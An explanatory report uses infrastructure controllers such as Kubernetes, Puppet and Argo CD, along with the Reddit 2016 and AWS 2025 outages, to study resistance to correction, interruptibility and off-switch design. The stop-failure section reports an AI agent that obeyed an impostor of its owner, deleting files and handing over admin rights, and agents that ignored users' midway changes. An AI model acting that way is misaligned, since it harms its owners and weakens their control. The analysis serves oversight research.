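# Infrastructure controllers as a test case for resistance to correction

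## What a controller is and how it holds a declared state

An infrastructure controller is a program that keeps a computer system in a state someone has declared, such as "three copies of this web server are running". It repeatedly compares the system's actual state with the declared state and acts to remove any difference. The best-known controllers belong to Kubernetes, open-source software from Google that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each running copy of a service is called a replica and runs in a unit called a pod.

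A controller replaces deleted pods to keep the running system in line with its declared state. *StatefulSet Basics*, an official Kubernetes tutorial, has the reader start a small web server with two replicas, the pods web-0 and web-1, and then delete both. Without further instruction, the controller creates a new web-0, which is running within two seconds of its creation, and then a new web-1, which is running within 34 seconds of its own. The new web-1 starts later because this type of controller creates its replicas in order. Later in the tutorial, the reader lowers the declared number of replicas from five to three, and two pods shut down. The controller doesn't replace them because the declaration now calls for only three pods, whereas deleting web-0 and web-1 left the declared number at two.

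### The control loop

Kubernetes' official description, *Controllers*, explains the mechanism with a thermostat. The temperature set on the dial is the declared state, the room's temperature is the actual state, and the thermostat switches equipment on or off to bring the room closer to the set temperature.

*Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (Burns, Grant and colleagues, 2016), Google's account of three successive systems for running software on clusters, describes how every Kubernetes object has a "spec" field, which holds its declared state, and a "status" field, which reports its actual state. People or other programs write the spec, and the controller writes the status. arc42's *Reconciliation Loops*, a short guide to the pattern, recommends keeping declared and actual state separate. If they shared a field, a controller's report could overwrite the owner's instruction.

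LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* (2026), a walkthrough from a training company, divides the loop into four steps: observe, compare, act, repeat. One pass of observing, comparing and acting is a reconciliation. For a controller that maintains replicas, let r be the declared number of replicas and y the number of matching pods the controller counts.

- If r − y is positive, the controller creates that many pods.
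- If r − y is negative, it deletes the surplus.
- If r − y is zero, it does nothing.

In LearnKube's example, the declared number of pods, r, is 3. When someone deletes a pod, the observed number, y, falls to 2, and the controller creates one. In Kubebuilder's *What is a Controller*, part of a manual for people who write controllers, r is 10 and y is 0, so the controller creates ten. Controllers also correct surpluses. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* describes a user who manually adds two pods to the three a controller already maintains. If the new pods' labels match those the controller counts, y becomes 5, r − y becomes −2, and the controller starts terminating both new pods within about a second.

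### Why the loop reads the current state

A program could also do this job by acting on each message it receives. Suppose a service has three replicas and an operator orders two more, then one fewer. The program ends with four replicas if both messages arrive. If the first gets lost, it ends with two, and nothing that happens later will repair the count. A controller that reads the declared number, four, and counts the pods will reach four whichever messages it missed.

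Engineers call the message-following design edge-triggered and the state-reading design level-triggered. Hockin (2017), in *Edge vs. Level triggered logic*, traces both terms to hardware, where a device signalled the processor over a wire. If the device sent only a brief voltage pulse, the processor could miss it and leave the device waiting forever. The level-triggered solution was to hold the new voltage until the processor had dealt with the device, so a late check worked as well as a prompt one. Hockin's lesson for Kubernetes is that "State is more useful than events".

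Kubernetes controllers do receive events, which reduce the load on the API server, the component through which every part of Kubernetes reads and changes the cluster's records. Thousands of controllers continually requesting the cluster's full state would put a heavy load on it. Hockin (2021) explains in *Kubernetes Controllers* that each controller therefore fetches the full list once, keeps a local copy, or cache, and subscribes to changes. An event updates the cache, and the controller then compares declared and actual state as before. LearnKube describes a further step, in which the controller discards the event's content and keeps only the names of objects that need attention in its work queue. Three quick changes to one object can therefore produce a single reconciliation, against the latest version.

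A controller that restarts after a crash needs no record of what it missed, because it lists everything again, rebuilds its cache and compares the result with the declared state. The only condition is that its actions must be safe to repeat. For example, "create a pod if there are fewer than three" is safe, but "create a pod" produces a duplicate on every retry.

Sun, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, turned this expectation into a formal definition of a correct controller, which they call eventually stable reconciliation. With r for the declared state, it reads:

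∀r. □desire(r) ⇝ □match(r)

Here desire(r) means that r is the current declaration, and match(r) means that the cluster fits it. The box means "now and at every later time", and the arrow means "eventually leads to". The definition requires that, for any declared state, if the declaration stops changing, the cluster eventually comes to match it (progress) and then keeps matching it (stability). It sets no deadline, and it requires nothing while the declaration keeps changing, because the controller may then never catch up.

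Real controllers often fall short of the definition. Sun and colleagues describe a controller that sets up ZooKeeper, a coordination service, by creating a network service, then a configuration, then the replicas. The controller crashes after the first step. When it restarts, it checks only whether the network service exists, finds that it does, and never creates the configuration. The job stays unfinished, although the controller does nothing visibly wrong. The team found that this was the dominant form of failure among the controller failures they studied. They also wrote three controllers together with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and the proofs exposed four deep bugs. Some of these bugs also existed in the widely used controllers the team had taken as references, where testing had missed them.

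Another weak point is the cache, the controller's local copy. Kubernetes (2026) warns that this copy can be out of date, for instance while the controller rebuilds it after a restart. According to arc42, a controller acting on an old copy can temporarily roll back a newer instruction. *Garen* (2026), a paper on making reconciliation more reliable, analysed 51 bugs of inconsistent state in Kubernetes controllers and found many of them unresolved. Controllers are designed to keep restoring the declared state, and most do so most of the time, but some incidents that look like resistance to correction are ordinary bugs.

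### What operators want from persistence

On a large cluster, some machine, program or network connection is always failing. Before controllers, an operator would log in to a machine, start a process, restart it when it crashed, and move it to another machine when the first one failed. A controller does this work at any hour without instructions. Burns and colleagues call the automatic restarting of unhealthy programs "a key building block for reliable distributed systems".

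Operators call this behaviour self-healing. Many controllers have a setting for it, and when it is on, the controller automatically reverses departures from the declared state. The Kubernetes documentation on self-healing lists replacing failed pods, moving work off failed machines and reattaching storage. It also notes that restarting a faulty program does not fix the fault. Repairs can also be slow. LearnKube reports that when a whole machine stops responding, Kubernetes waits five minutes by default before moving its pods, and may wait another six before attaching their storage elsewhere. The first delay is meant to keep a brief network fault from triggering a mass relocation, and the second to avoid attaching one disk to two machines, which can corrupt the data.

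Most important for this report, the loop needs very little information. A replica controller replaces pods that have been deleted or terminated "for any reason", in the words of the Kubernetes documentation. A failed power supply and an engineer's considered decision can both reduce y by one, leaving the same error, r − y. Control engineers call any such outside influence a disturbance, and the mathematics of cancelling disturbances treats well-meant ones the same as any others.

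### The kinds of controller

Five kinds of controller recur in the incidents and models. They all run the same loop but differ in what they read and what they can change.

| Controller | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Replica controller | The declared number of replicas; the pods whose labels match | Creates and deletes pods |
| Scheduler | Pods that have no machine yet; the machines available | The record of which machine a pod belongs to |
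| Autoscaler | Measurements of load; a target level | The declared number of replicas, or the number of machines |
| Configuration manager | A description of the files, software packages and services a machine should have | Those files, packages and services |
| Deployment controller | Declared state in a Git repository; the matching objects in the cluster | Those objects, including the declared states of other controllers |

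The replica controller, the one in the arithmetic above, creates pods but does not choose where they run. The Kubernetes scheduler watches for new pods without a machine and finds the best machine for each. Polencic, writing for LearnKube, says it takes pods from its queue one at a time, choosing a machine for each and then writing the choice to the database. The scheduler's implicit declared state is that every pod should have a machine.

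An autoscaler adjusts the declared number of replicas, r, that the replica controller maintains. The one described in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* compares resource use with its target every 15 seconds by default. A typical configuration aims at 50 per cent processor use and allows between three and ten replicas. When load rises, the autoscaler raises r, and the replica controller starts the extra pods. Other autoscalers add or remove whole machines by sending requests to a system outside the cluster, usually a cloud provider.

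Stacking controllers in this way is a deliberate choice. Burns and colleagues contrast it with a central program that directs everything, which is easier to build at first but tends to become brittle when something unexpected happens. The drawback of stacking is that no single component has a view of the whole system. In LearnKube's account of how a new service starts, each controller writes a record for the next one to read, rather than calling it directly.

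Configuration managers, such as Puppet, are older than Kubernetes and apply the loop to individual machines. On each run, the program reads a description of how the machine should be set up, including the contents of its configuration files, and rewrites whatever differs. If an engineer edits one of those files during an emergency, the next run may restore the old version.

A deployment controller such as Argo CD takes its declared state from Git, a system that stores every version of a set of files and records who changed them. arc42 calls this practice by its usual name, GitOps. The versioned files state what should be running, and a reconciliation loop enforces them. This gives a team a history of changes and a place to review them, and it also moves the authoritative declaration out of the cluster. If someone edits a declared state inside the cluster, they change only a copy, and a controller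 with self-healing turned on will restore it from the version in Git.

### In what sense a controller seeks a goal

Engineers readily describe controllers in terms of purpose. HackerNoon's *Level Triggering and Reconciliation in Kubernetes* quotes Joe Beda, one of the founders of Kubernetes, on the "goal seeking behavior of the control loop". Beda credits this behavior with keeping the system stable despite unnoticed bugs. The phrase is accurate in a limited sense, because a controller has a target, gets feedback about how far the system is from it, and keeps bringing the system back to it from many starting points and after many kinds of interference.

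A controller lacks much of what people usually mean by having a goal. It does not plan. LearnKube stresses that each controller computes only the next step, and that the final arrangement results from many such steps. Fussell (2026), in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question*, finds that controllers and AI agents are both oriented towards an outcome, but notes that a controller cannot choose a novel action because a developer has written its reconciliation logic in advance. Some autoscalers forecast load, but the loop contains no model of the people who run the system, what they intend, or when they might step in.

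The declared target is also less strict than it sounds. In the Kubernetes example of pods made by hand, the outcome changes if the two pods exist before the controller does. The controller then adopts both and creates only one more. The hand-made pods run a different program from the one in the controller's template, but the controller counts them towards the three because their labels match. Whoever declared "three replicas" presumably wanted three copies of the service, but the controller only ensures that there are three pods with the right label.

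A controller corrects the system's departures from r, but it also does nothing to protect r itself from revision. If someone with permission to edit r changes it from five to three, the loop works towards three as persistently as it worked towards five. The formal definition above likewise requires the cluster to match the current declaration, whatever its content.

Two terms from AI safety research apply here. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept, and not undermine, attempts to correct, change or stop it; the formal conditions for it are demanding. Interruptibility means that people can stop or override a system without it preventing them or behaving worse afterwards. Controllers fit neither definition neatly, because they accept a new declaration at once but can undo a human repair within seconds. FINOS's *Declarative Workload Orchestration*, from a catalogue of threats to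 cloud systems, lists a security threat of this kind, in which a controller with too much authority keeps restoring an unsafe configuration and overwriting manual repairs.

Controllers are a useful test case because we can explain their failures without supposing that they resist anyone. These failures show how much apparent resistance to correction a target, feedback and persistence can produce by themselves. It is unclear how much of this carries over to agents that can also predict a correction and act before it comes. Some remedies that work on controllers, such as editing the declared state or switching the loop off, may work only because controllers lack that ability.

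## Why controllers undo human fixes

One way to change a controlled system is a direct fix, which changes the running system but not the declared state. Examples include adding a pod, editing a file on a server or stopping a program by hand. The other way is to edit the declared state and let the controller change the system. Both may work equally well at first, but the controller tends to undo a direct fix because it treats the fix as a disturbance rather than an instruction, as it would an edit to the declared state.

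### A push and an instruction in one model

Let x be the quantity under control, such as the number of running replicas, and split it into two parts:

x = u + d

Here u is the controller's own contribution and d is the disturbance, meaning whatever anyone or anything else contributes. On each reconciliation the controller measures x and adjusts its contribution by a fraction k of the error:

u ← u + k(r − x)

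Control engineers call this integral control because u accumulates past errors. The controller has only the total, x, and the declaration, r, and never measures d separately.

Suppose r = 3, k = 0.5, and the controller supplies all three replicas, so u = 3 and d = 0. The error is zero and nothing happens. An engineer then decides that the service needs five replicas and adds two by hand, which makes d = 2 and x = 5. The controller finds an error of −2 and lowers u by one. The table follows this case for three passes, next to a second case in which the engineer adds nothing by hand and changes r from 3 to 5. (The model allows fractions of a replica, which real controllers do not.)

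| Passes completed | Direct fix: u | Direct fix: x | Direct fix: r − x | New declaration: x | New declaration: r − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.25 | −0.25 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

In both cases the size of the error runs 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25. Each pass multiplies the error by 1 − k, so it shrinks toward zero for any k between 0 and 2. With k = 1 it disappears in one pass, as with the replica controller in the previous section. The system settles at x = r and u = r − d, so the final value of x does not depend on d.

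In this model, the engineer's two extra replicas remain, since d is still 2, but the controller has withdrawn two of its own. If the engineer now removes the extra replicas, x drops to 1 before the controller can build u up again, and the service is worse off for a while than if nobody had touched it. To hold x at five instead, the engineer has to add another replica on every pass, because the controller removes one each time.

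Raising k doesn't help either. A controller with a higher k (up to 1) carries out new declarations faster, but it also cancels direct fixes faster, at the same rate. Making the direct fix and changing the declaration together does work. With d = 2 and r = 5, x is 5 immediately and the error is zero, so the controller leaves the fix in place.

### Self-healing in Argo CD

The deployment controller Argo CD makes reversing direct fixes optional. According to *Automated Sync Policy*, part of its official documentation, automated synchronisation applies new versions from Git to the cluster, but a live change in the cluster does not trigger it by default. Argo CD attempts synchronisation only once for each combination of a Git version and an application's parameters. A direct fix changes neither, so it can stay once that attempt has succeeded. It may last only until someone commits a new version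 to Git, which triggers another synchronisation.

With self-healing on, Argo CD reverses a direct fix after five seconds by default. Even in an emergency, the same change made through the approved route, a commit to Git, may not take effect for minutes, because automatic synchronisation runs every two to three minutes by default.

Argo CD's documentation describes two more cases in which Git takes precedence over live changes. Engineers cannot use the rollback function, which returns an application to an earlier version, while automated synchronisation is on. A rollback changes the cluster but not Git, so it is a direct fix in the sense used here. Live changes can also be overwritten when self-healing is off. If an application combines several sources, a change in one can trigger a synchronisation even though the others have not changed. The documentation's advice for such cases is to consider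 disabling automated synchronisation altogether.

### The Reddit outage of August 2016

On 11 August 2016 the discussion site Reddit went down after one controller reversed a deliberate human action and another acted on the result. The best account is *Reddit's Architecture* (Williams, 2017), from a talk by the engineer who led Reddit's infrastructure team. It compares the plan for that day with what happened, and the transcript of the talk, *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, adds the timing and some of the reasons.

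Reddit's autoscaler monitored how busy the site's servers were and raised or lowered the number it requested from Amazon's cloud. It determined which servers were healthy using ZooKeeper, a coordination service where a small program on every server registered that the server existed. The autoscaler replaced servers that appeared to have failed, including cache servers, which hold frequently requested data in memory. It never changed the number of cache servers.

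Reddit was moving from an older part of Amazon's cloud to a newer private network, and the ZooKeeper cluster was the last piece to go. The engineers planned to

1. launch a new ZooKeeper cluster in the new network,
2. stop the autoscaler,
3. point the registration program on every server at the new cluster,
4. point the autoscaler at the new cluster,
5. restart the autoscaler.

Williams's slide adds a sixth step, "Nobody knows anything happened."

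The engineers had completed the first two steps and were about a third of the way through the next when Puppet, the configuration manager, made its half-hourly run on the autoscaler's machine and started the autoscaler again. The autoscaler still read the old ZooKeeper cluster because the engineers had not yet reached the fourth step. It treated all the servers that had moved to the new cluster as unhealthy and terminated them, about a third of Reddit's servers in total. According to Reddit's statement, which an incident database quotes in *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, this took 16 seconds.

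The engineers soon understood the cause, but the repair was slow. Replacement servers took time to start, and the new cache servers started with no data. Requests that the caches normally handled went straight to the databases and overloaded them, so the engineers had to refill the caches gradually. The site was unavailable for about an hour and a half and slow for about another hour and a half.

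Some secondary accounts get the story wrong. The incident database dates the outage to 2017, but The Next Web covered it in *Reddit is down so expect a population boom in about 9 months* (2016). The Register reported that Reddit had switched off ZooKeeper and that the package management system had switched it back on, but the program switched off and back on was the autoscaler.

The database entry is also wrong to say that the package manager reversed the change because it detected that someone had made it manually. Puppet doesn't need to detect manual changes, because it reapplies the machine's configuration every 30 minutes by default, according to Puppet's *Man Page* (2026). It starts a service that should be running whether the service crashed or an engineer stopped it. The engineers' second step changed the running system directly, so it lasted only until the next pass. The length of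 the interval made this worse, because a direct fix can appear to work for up to half an hour before Puppet reverses it.

If the engineers had changed Puppet's configuration to keep the autoscaler stopped, the same half-hourly run would have enforced that change, stopping the autoscaler again if a colleague had started it too early.

The outage occurred because Puppet restarted the autoscaler while the data was half-migrated. Either fault alone would have been harmless. Only the restart is a case of a controller undoing a correction. The damage was so large because the autoscaler could terminate hundreds of servers without any check on whether that was plausible.

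Williams proposed putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, so that the program would quit immediately if Puppet restarted it. This is a second direct fix, and it would work only as long as Puppet did not also manage the script's contents. Williams also proposed a limit that Reddit built into its next autoscaler, which refuses to act on too many servers at once. The limit helps whatever the cause of the error, but it does not keep the autoscaler off after a person stops it.

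Earlier that year, automatic repair at Reddit had gone wrong after another human intervention. During a major news event, one busy thread was slowing down comments across the site, so engineers moved it to its own processing queue. New comments in the thread then overtook older ones still waiting in the main queue, leaving replies without the comments they answered. The site's repair code detected the inconsistency and requested a recalculation every time someone viewed the page. These requests filled the queue system's memory, and voting, commenting and posting froze until the engineers restarted the system, which lost the waiting messages. The repair code left the engineers' change in place but responded to its side effect as it would have to any other damage.

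### Off switches inside declared states

At Reddit, Puppet's declared state specified whether the autoscaler should be running. After engineers stopped the autoscaler, Puppet restarted it, as it would have restarted any other service in its configuration, and the autoscaler then destroyed part of the site. From outside, the engineers saw a program come back after they had stopped it. The autoscaler did nothing to keep itself running, and neither program had a tendency to resist shutdown. The restart resulted from how people had combined the two programs.

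*What breaks our systems* (Nolan, 2018), a classification of severe outages, cites Reddit as a case of automation interfering with the people who run it. It recommends that automation always have a quick way to turn it off, either entirely or for some of its targets. The advice is sound, but Reddit's engineers used their autoscaler's off switch and it was not enough. An off switch also has to be outside every other controller's declared state, or the person using it has to change that state too.

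The same layering can defeat an edit to a declared state. Red Hat sells OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, with an add-on called Pipelines for building and delivering software. An operator program, a controller that installs and maintains one application, manages the add-on. In Red Hat's fault report *Pipelines operator scaling deployment in conflict with HPA*, users described an autoscaler that kept raising one component from one replica to three or more, but each time the number instantly fell back to one. Pods started and immediately terminated, and some got stuck while terminating and piled up. The users tried to stabilize the component by limiting the autoscaler to one pod, but the operator program eventually overwrote that limit.

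The users did the right thing according to the model's rule, because they edited the autoscaler's declared limits, which the autoscaler follows. But the operator program maintained those limits as part of its own declared state, so it treated the edit as a disturbance.

Adding a second layer to the model reproduces the pattern. Suppose an outer controller resets r to 3 after every third pass of the inner one. An engineer changes r to 5. Over three passes x rises to 4, 4.5 and 4.75, and the change seems to be working. Then the outer controller resets r, and the inner controller, which has followed its declaration throughout, lowers x to 3.875, then to 3.44, and so on back toward 3.

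The users found that the autoscaler worked without interference once they scaled down the operator program. After Red Hat's eventual fix, the operator program no longer resets the replica count when a user or another program in the cluster changes it, though an upgrade of the operator program still does. The release note covers the replica count but does not mention the autoscaler's limits, which the users had edited. In version 1.12.0 the operator program took control of the replica count again, and Red Hat recorded a new conflict between two controllers writing the same setting. Red Hat's *Operator reverts the number of replicas set automatically*, a 2025 report on a different product, ends with a simpler fix. The developers deleted the replica count from the defaults of that product's operator program, which works because a controller restores only settings that have been declared.

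Argo CD's documentation describes a similar arrangement as deliberate. A controller called ApplicationSet generates many Argo CD applications from one template. Each application's record includes the setting that turns automated synchronisation on or off. An engineer can change that setting for a standalone application, but according to the documentation, the change has "no effect" if ApplicationSet manages the application.

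Argo CD's *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* explains why the controller undoes manual edits. In an example from an older version of the text, an engineer edits one of three generated applications to debug it, and ApplicationSet immediately restores the version in the template. All the applications must match the template so that nobody has to worry about subtle differences between them. The developers nevertheless listed the lack of support for manual edits as a limitation and mentioned an open discussion about it.

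Later versions of Argo CD added exemptions, which let engineers tell ApplicationSet to ignore particular fields. The newer documentation lists temporarily turning off synchronisation as one of the most common reasons to use them. The engineer first exempts the relevant field, then turns synchronisation off. Exemptions can still fail. Suppose an application uses two repositories, ApplicationSet ignores the version of the first, and an engineer points that first repository at a version containing a bug fix. The fix stays in place until someone changes the version of the second repository. ApplicationSet then reverses that change by replacing the whole list of repositories, which also removes the bug fix.

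So before making a change, an engineer has to find the highest declared state that covers it. In *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity*, Nolan (2019) writes that administrators once changed systems directly but now manage "the systems that operate the systems", and argues that this distance from the running system is a critical weakness of such designs. Nolan compares administrators to mission control during the Apollo 13 accident. Mission control had detailed measurements but was still confused, while the astronauts had felt the jolt and seen oxygen venting from the spacecraft. Nolan also thinks it is probably impossible to work out all the potential interactions between several such systems, even when each works correctly.

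### Resistance and robustness

Engineers who turn on self-healing usually know that it will reverse their colleagues' work. *Configuration drift* (Guinan, Tamboli and Jansen, 2024) describes what happens without it. A team member fixes a performance problem by changing a service's resource allocation directly in the live cluster, which then no longer matches Git. Test clusters built from the same files now differ from the live one, other team members don't know about the change, and the next deployment may behave unexpectedly. People who try to repair the resulting faults often make more unrecorded changes. At worst, the accumulated differences leave security holes open or bring the application down.

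In this view, reversing a direct fix is robustness, the ability to keep working as specified despite disturbances. From the Reddit engineers' point of view, the same mechanism is resistance to correction. In the model, both mean that the final value of x does not depend on d.

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer et al., 2025) offers definitions that help to separate the two. Under its definitions, an AI system is robust to a factor if the relation between the system's inputs and outputs stays the same for any two values of that factor within stated bounds, and sensitive to a factor if that relation changes by roughly a specified amount when the factor changes. Designers have to list in advance which factors the system should be robust to and which it should be sensitive to. The controller in the model is robust to d and sensitive to r. On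 this approach, a controller resists correction when people entitled to direct it send their correction through a channel that its designers made it robust to.

This definition faces a difficult case when two people make the same edit. Suppose the declared state of a service limits which network addresses may reach it. An engineer allows an extra address so that a colleague can diagnose a fault. Later, an intruder who has broken into the cluster allows the same address. Self-healing removes the address both times. Most people would call the first reversal resistance, or at least a nuisance, but would say the second is what self-healing is for.

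The loop cannot treat the two edits differently, because its next action depends only on u, r and x, which are the same on both nights. Changing k would not help, and neither would a more sophisticated rule with the same inputs. Such a controller either cancels both edits or accepts both. Red Hat's fix for Pipelines accepts both, because the operator program leaves the replica count alone no matter who changed it. Users can now correct the setting, but the operator no longer protects it from changes by anyone else with access.

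A controller needs further information to tell the engineer from the intruder, and in practice most of it comes from permissions. The engineer is allowed to commit changes to Git, perhaps after a colleague's review, and the intruder is not. The distinction therefore depends on rules outside the control loop about who can edit r, and an intruder can get around those rules. An intruder with the engineer's stolen password can commit the opening to Git, and the controller will then apply it everywhere and reverse any attempt to close it by hand, treating the repair as a disturbance.

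Knowing who made an edit isn't always enough to tell whether reversing it counts as resistance. In the example from Guinan and colleagues, the team member is honest and the change solves a real problem, but the answer depends on whether the team allows people to change the live cluster directly, and teams differ. At Reddit, the change was clearly authorised, because stopping the autoscaler was a step in the engineers' own plan. Resistance in this sense depends on the controller's relation to the people with authority over it, so observing its behaviour alone isn't enough to identify it.

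Ullrich and colleagues also argue that interventions resemble control inputs more than disturbances, which seems to contradict treating human fixes as disturbances. In control engineering, a control input is a deliberate action that changes a system's state, and an intervention is deliberate too. The researchers concede that interventions usually just occur, as disturbances do, but point out that a system should be robust against disturbances, whereas interventions are supposed to have an effect.

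They use "interventions" to mean deliberate changes to the process that produces an AI system's data, such as a traffic light that alters how the cars around a self-driving vehicle will move. They are not discussing people who correct a controller, but their argument is half right when applied to the model x = u + d. The controlled system responds to two units from an engineer exactly as it responds to two units from the controller. For the controller, however, the engineer's fix is part of a total that does not match r, and nothing in that total shows that the engineer made the change on purpose.

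Ullrich and colleagues allow for this, since they class unknown interventions as disturbances. The engineer knows about a direct fix, but the controller, which determines what gets cancelled, has no information about it. Announcing the fix to the controller can prevent the cancellation. Let m be the total of all announced pushes, and let the controller act on the error r + m − x. With r = 3, d = 2 and m = 2, the error is zero and the fix stays. This is the same arithmetic as changing the declaration from 3 to 5, and it raises the same question of permissions, because anyone who can write m can move the system as freely as someone who can write r.

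## Stopping, pausing and restarting a controller

An engineer whose direct fixes keep disappearing can switch the controller off before making the next one. Reddit's engineers did this in 2016, and Puppet switched their autoscaler back on. Even if it had stayed off, they would have had to restart it eventually, and it would then have faced a changed set of servers. Interruptibility therefore has to cover the whole period from the order to stop until the controller is running normally again. A controller is interruptible if it passes three tests:

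- The stop takes effect: once someone orders it, the controller's actions cease.
- The stop holds: nothing restarts the controller until someone with authority does.
- Resuming is safe: the restarted controller moves the system toward its declared state without causing new damage.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for more when the system is an AI agent. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the mechanisms they use to do this.

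### How stops fail

Stopping a controller may not stop work it has already passed to another controller. Suppose a deployment controller has just changed a service's declared number of replicas from 3 to 50 by mistake. If an engineer then switches off the deployment controller, 47 new pods will still appear, because the replica controller already has its instruction. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which proposes safeguards for large groups of AI agents, recommends tracking every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated to another agent.

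In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly the technical means for AI agents and the legal authority for informational and economic harms.

A stop may take effect but not last, as at Reddit. The opposite fault is an off switch that anyone can use. Perez cites an AI agent that obeyed a stranger whose only disguise was a display name copied from the owner's. At the stranger's request, the agent erased its files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off.

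Lawmakers have given little attention to restarting systems after a stop. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops them in a safe state. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully sets out when operation may resume.

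Stopping can itself be dangerous. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and an abrupt halt may release them all at once. Standards for machinery therefore distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop followed by a cut of power. Software controllers rarely hold anything so volatile, but they do store estimates of the system's state, pending work and accumulated corrections, all of which can become invalid during a pause. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested AI agents on website tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew their requests midway. Across six models, the agents often continued with outdated assumptions after the interruption.

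### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one set of controllers disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in Pacific time. During the disruption, engineers restarted one controller and switched off two others.

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers (machines that spread requests over many servers) should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and in what proportions. Another program, the DNS Enactor, updates DNS to match the latest plan. The plan is the declared state, and the Enactor is the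 controller. Three Enactors do this work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the current one. It then works through DynamoDB's names, retrying whenever another Enactor is working on the same name. That night one Enactor fell far behind. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the delay in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as a machine-made transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Enactors use a lock to take turns, and one that fails to get it waits before trying again. This Enactor failed several times in a row, which was very unusual. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.

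The delayed Enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main regional name. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. At the same moment, the second Enactor, having finished its own updates, started a clean-up that deletes plans many generations old. The plan now in force was one of these, so the clean-up deleted it at 11:48 PM, which removed every address for the main name.

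Normally the next plan would soon have repaired the damage. But each update also saves the plan in force, so that operators can return to it if the new one goes badly. No plan was in force, so there was nothing to save, and the Enactors' code could not handle that case. A feature meant to help people reverse the controller's actions therefore prevented the controller from repairing the damage itself. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* criticized AWS's report for not explaining why one Enactor had slowed down and why another had deleted the records. Howard's talk largely explains both.

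Engineers traced the fault to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 AM. Many of their repair tools depended on a working Enactor, so the engineers had to fix some of them first. They restored the records at 2:25 AM, and customers reconnected over the next fifteen minutes as old DNS records expired.

Nobody had paused the slow Enactor on purpose, but a badly designed pause could have caused the same overwrite. An operator could have frozen an Enactor between its check and its update, then released it an hour later. Repeating the check immediately before each update would have shortened the gap between them, and making the check part of the update itself would have eliminated it.

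#### The lease manager and the failover

Restoring DynamoDB did not restore everything that depended on it. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has a manager program that holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but a physical machine without a lease could not host new ones.

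At 2:25 AM the manager began re-establishing leases across the whole region. It had so many machines to process that attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued further attempts for the same machines. AWS describes its condition as "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established recovery procedure. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted selected machines that ran the manager, which emptied those machines' queues. By 5:28 AM every physical machine had a lease again.

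The program that sends network settings to new virtual servers then developed its own backlog, so new servers started without working connections. A health checker for AWS's load balancers tested some of these servers too early, found them unreachable and removed them from service, then returned them when the next test succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health checker and slowed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took whole zones' capacity out of service, including healthy machines.

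At 9:36 AM engineers disabled the automatic failover. The healthy machines came back into service and the connection errors ended. The failover stayed off until 2:09 PM, when the engineers safely turned it back on, shortly after EC2 had fully recovered. Turning it back on at 9:40 AM might well have removed good capacity again, because new servers were still waiting for their network settings.

#### The worldwide switch-off

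The fault in the Enactors could have occurred in any AWS region at any time, so engineers disabled the DNS Planner and the Enactors everywhere. According to Kazuya's transcript, they finished at 5:38 AM Pacific time. The directory kept the last plan that each region had received, so DynamoDB continued to run. Engineers could no longer add capacity automatically, which they could tolerate because they plan capacity weeks or months ahead.

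For eight days, leaving the declared state frozen was safer than letting the controller keep updating it. Before turning the automation back on, the team modelled it mathematically and compared the model with the code. The original design was correct, but the code had drifted from it over the years. The team had a validated fix by 22 October, installed it in a first region by 24 October, and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October.

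### Wind-up: corrections stored during a pause

Stored-up corrections can make a controller resume badly even when its measurements are fresh and its queue is empty. This can happen in the model from the previous section, where the controller adjusts its contribution u on each pass by the rule u ← u + k(r − x), and the system's state x normally follows u.

Suppose the declared number of replicas, r, is 10, but only seven are running, all of them supplied by the controller. Engineers pause the controller by blocking its requests, but its calculations continue. The error stays at 3 for ten passes. With k = 0.5, each pass adds 1.5 to u, so u climbs from 7 to 22. When the engineers lift the block, the controller starts 15 more replicas, although only three were missing.

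Control engineers call this wind-up. It occurs whenever a controller accumulates errors while its actions have no effect. For example, when a car with cruise control climbs a hill too steep for its engine, the stored correction keeps growing even though the throttle is fully open, and the car overshoots its set speed once the road levels out. The stored amount is the error times k times the number of passes, so doubling the length of a pause doubles the stored amount.

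The usual remedy, anti-windup, feeds the controller's actual effect back into its calculation. In its simplest form, the rule becomes u ← v + k(r − x), where v is the contribution that reaches the system. During the pause v stays at 7, so u is 8.5 after one pass and still 8.5 after ten. The table shows how many replicas run after the block ends under each rule.

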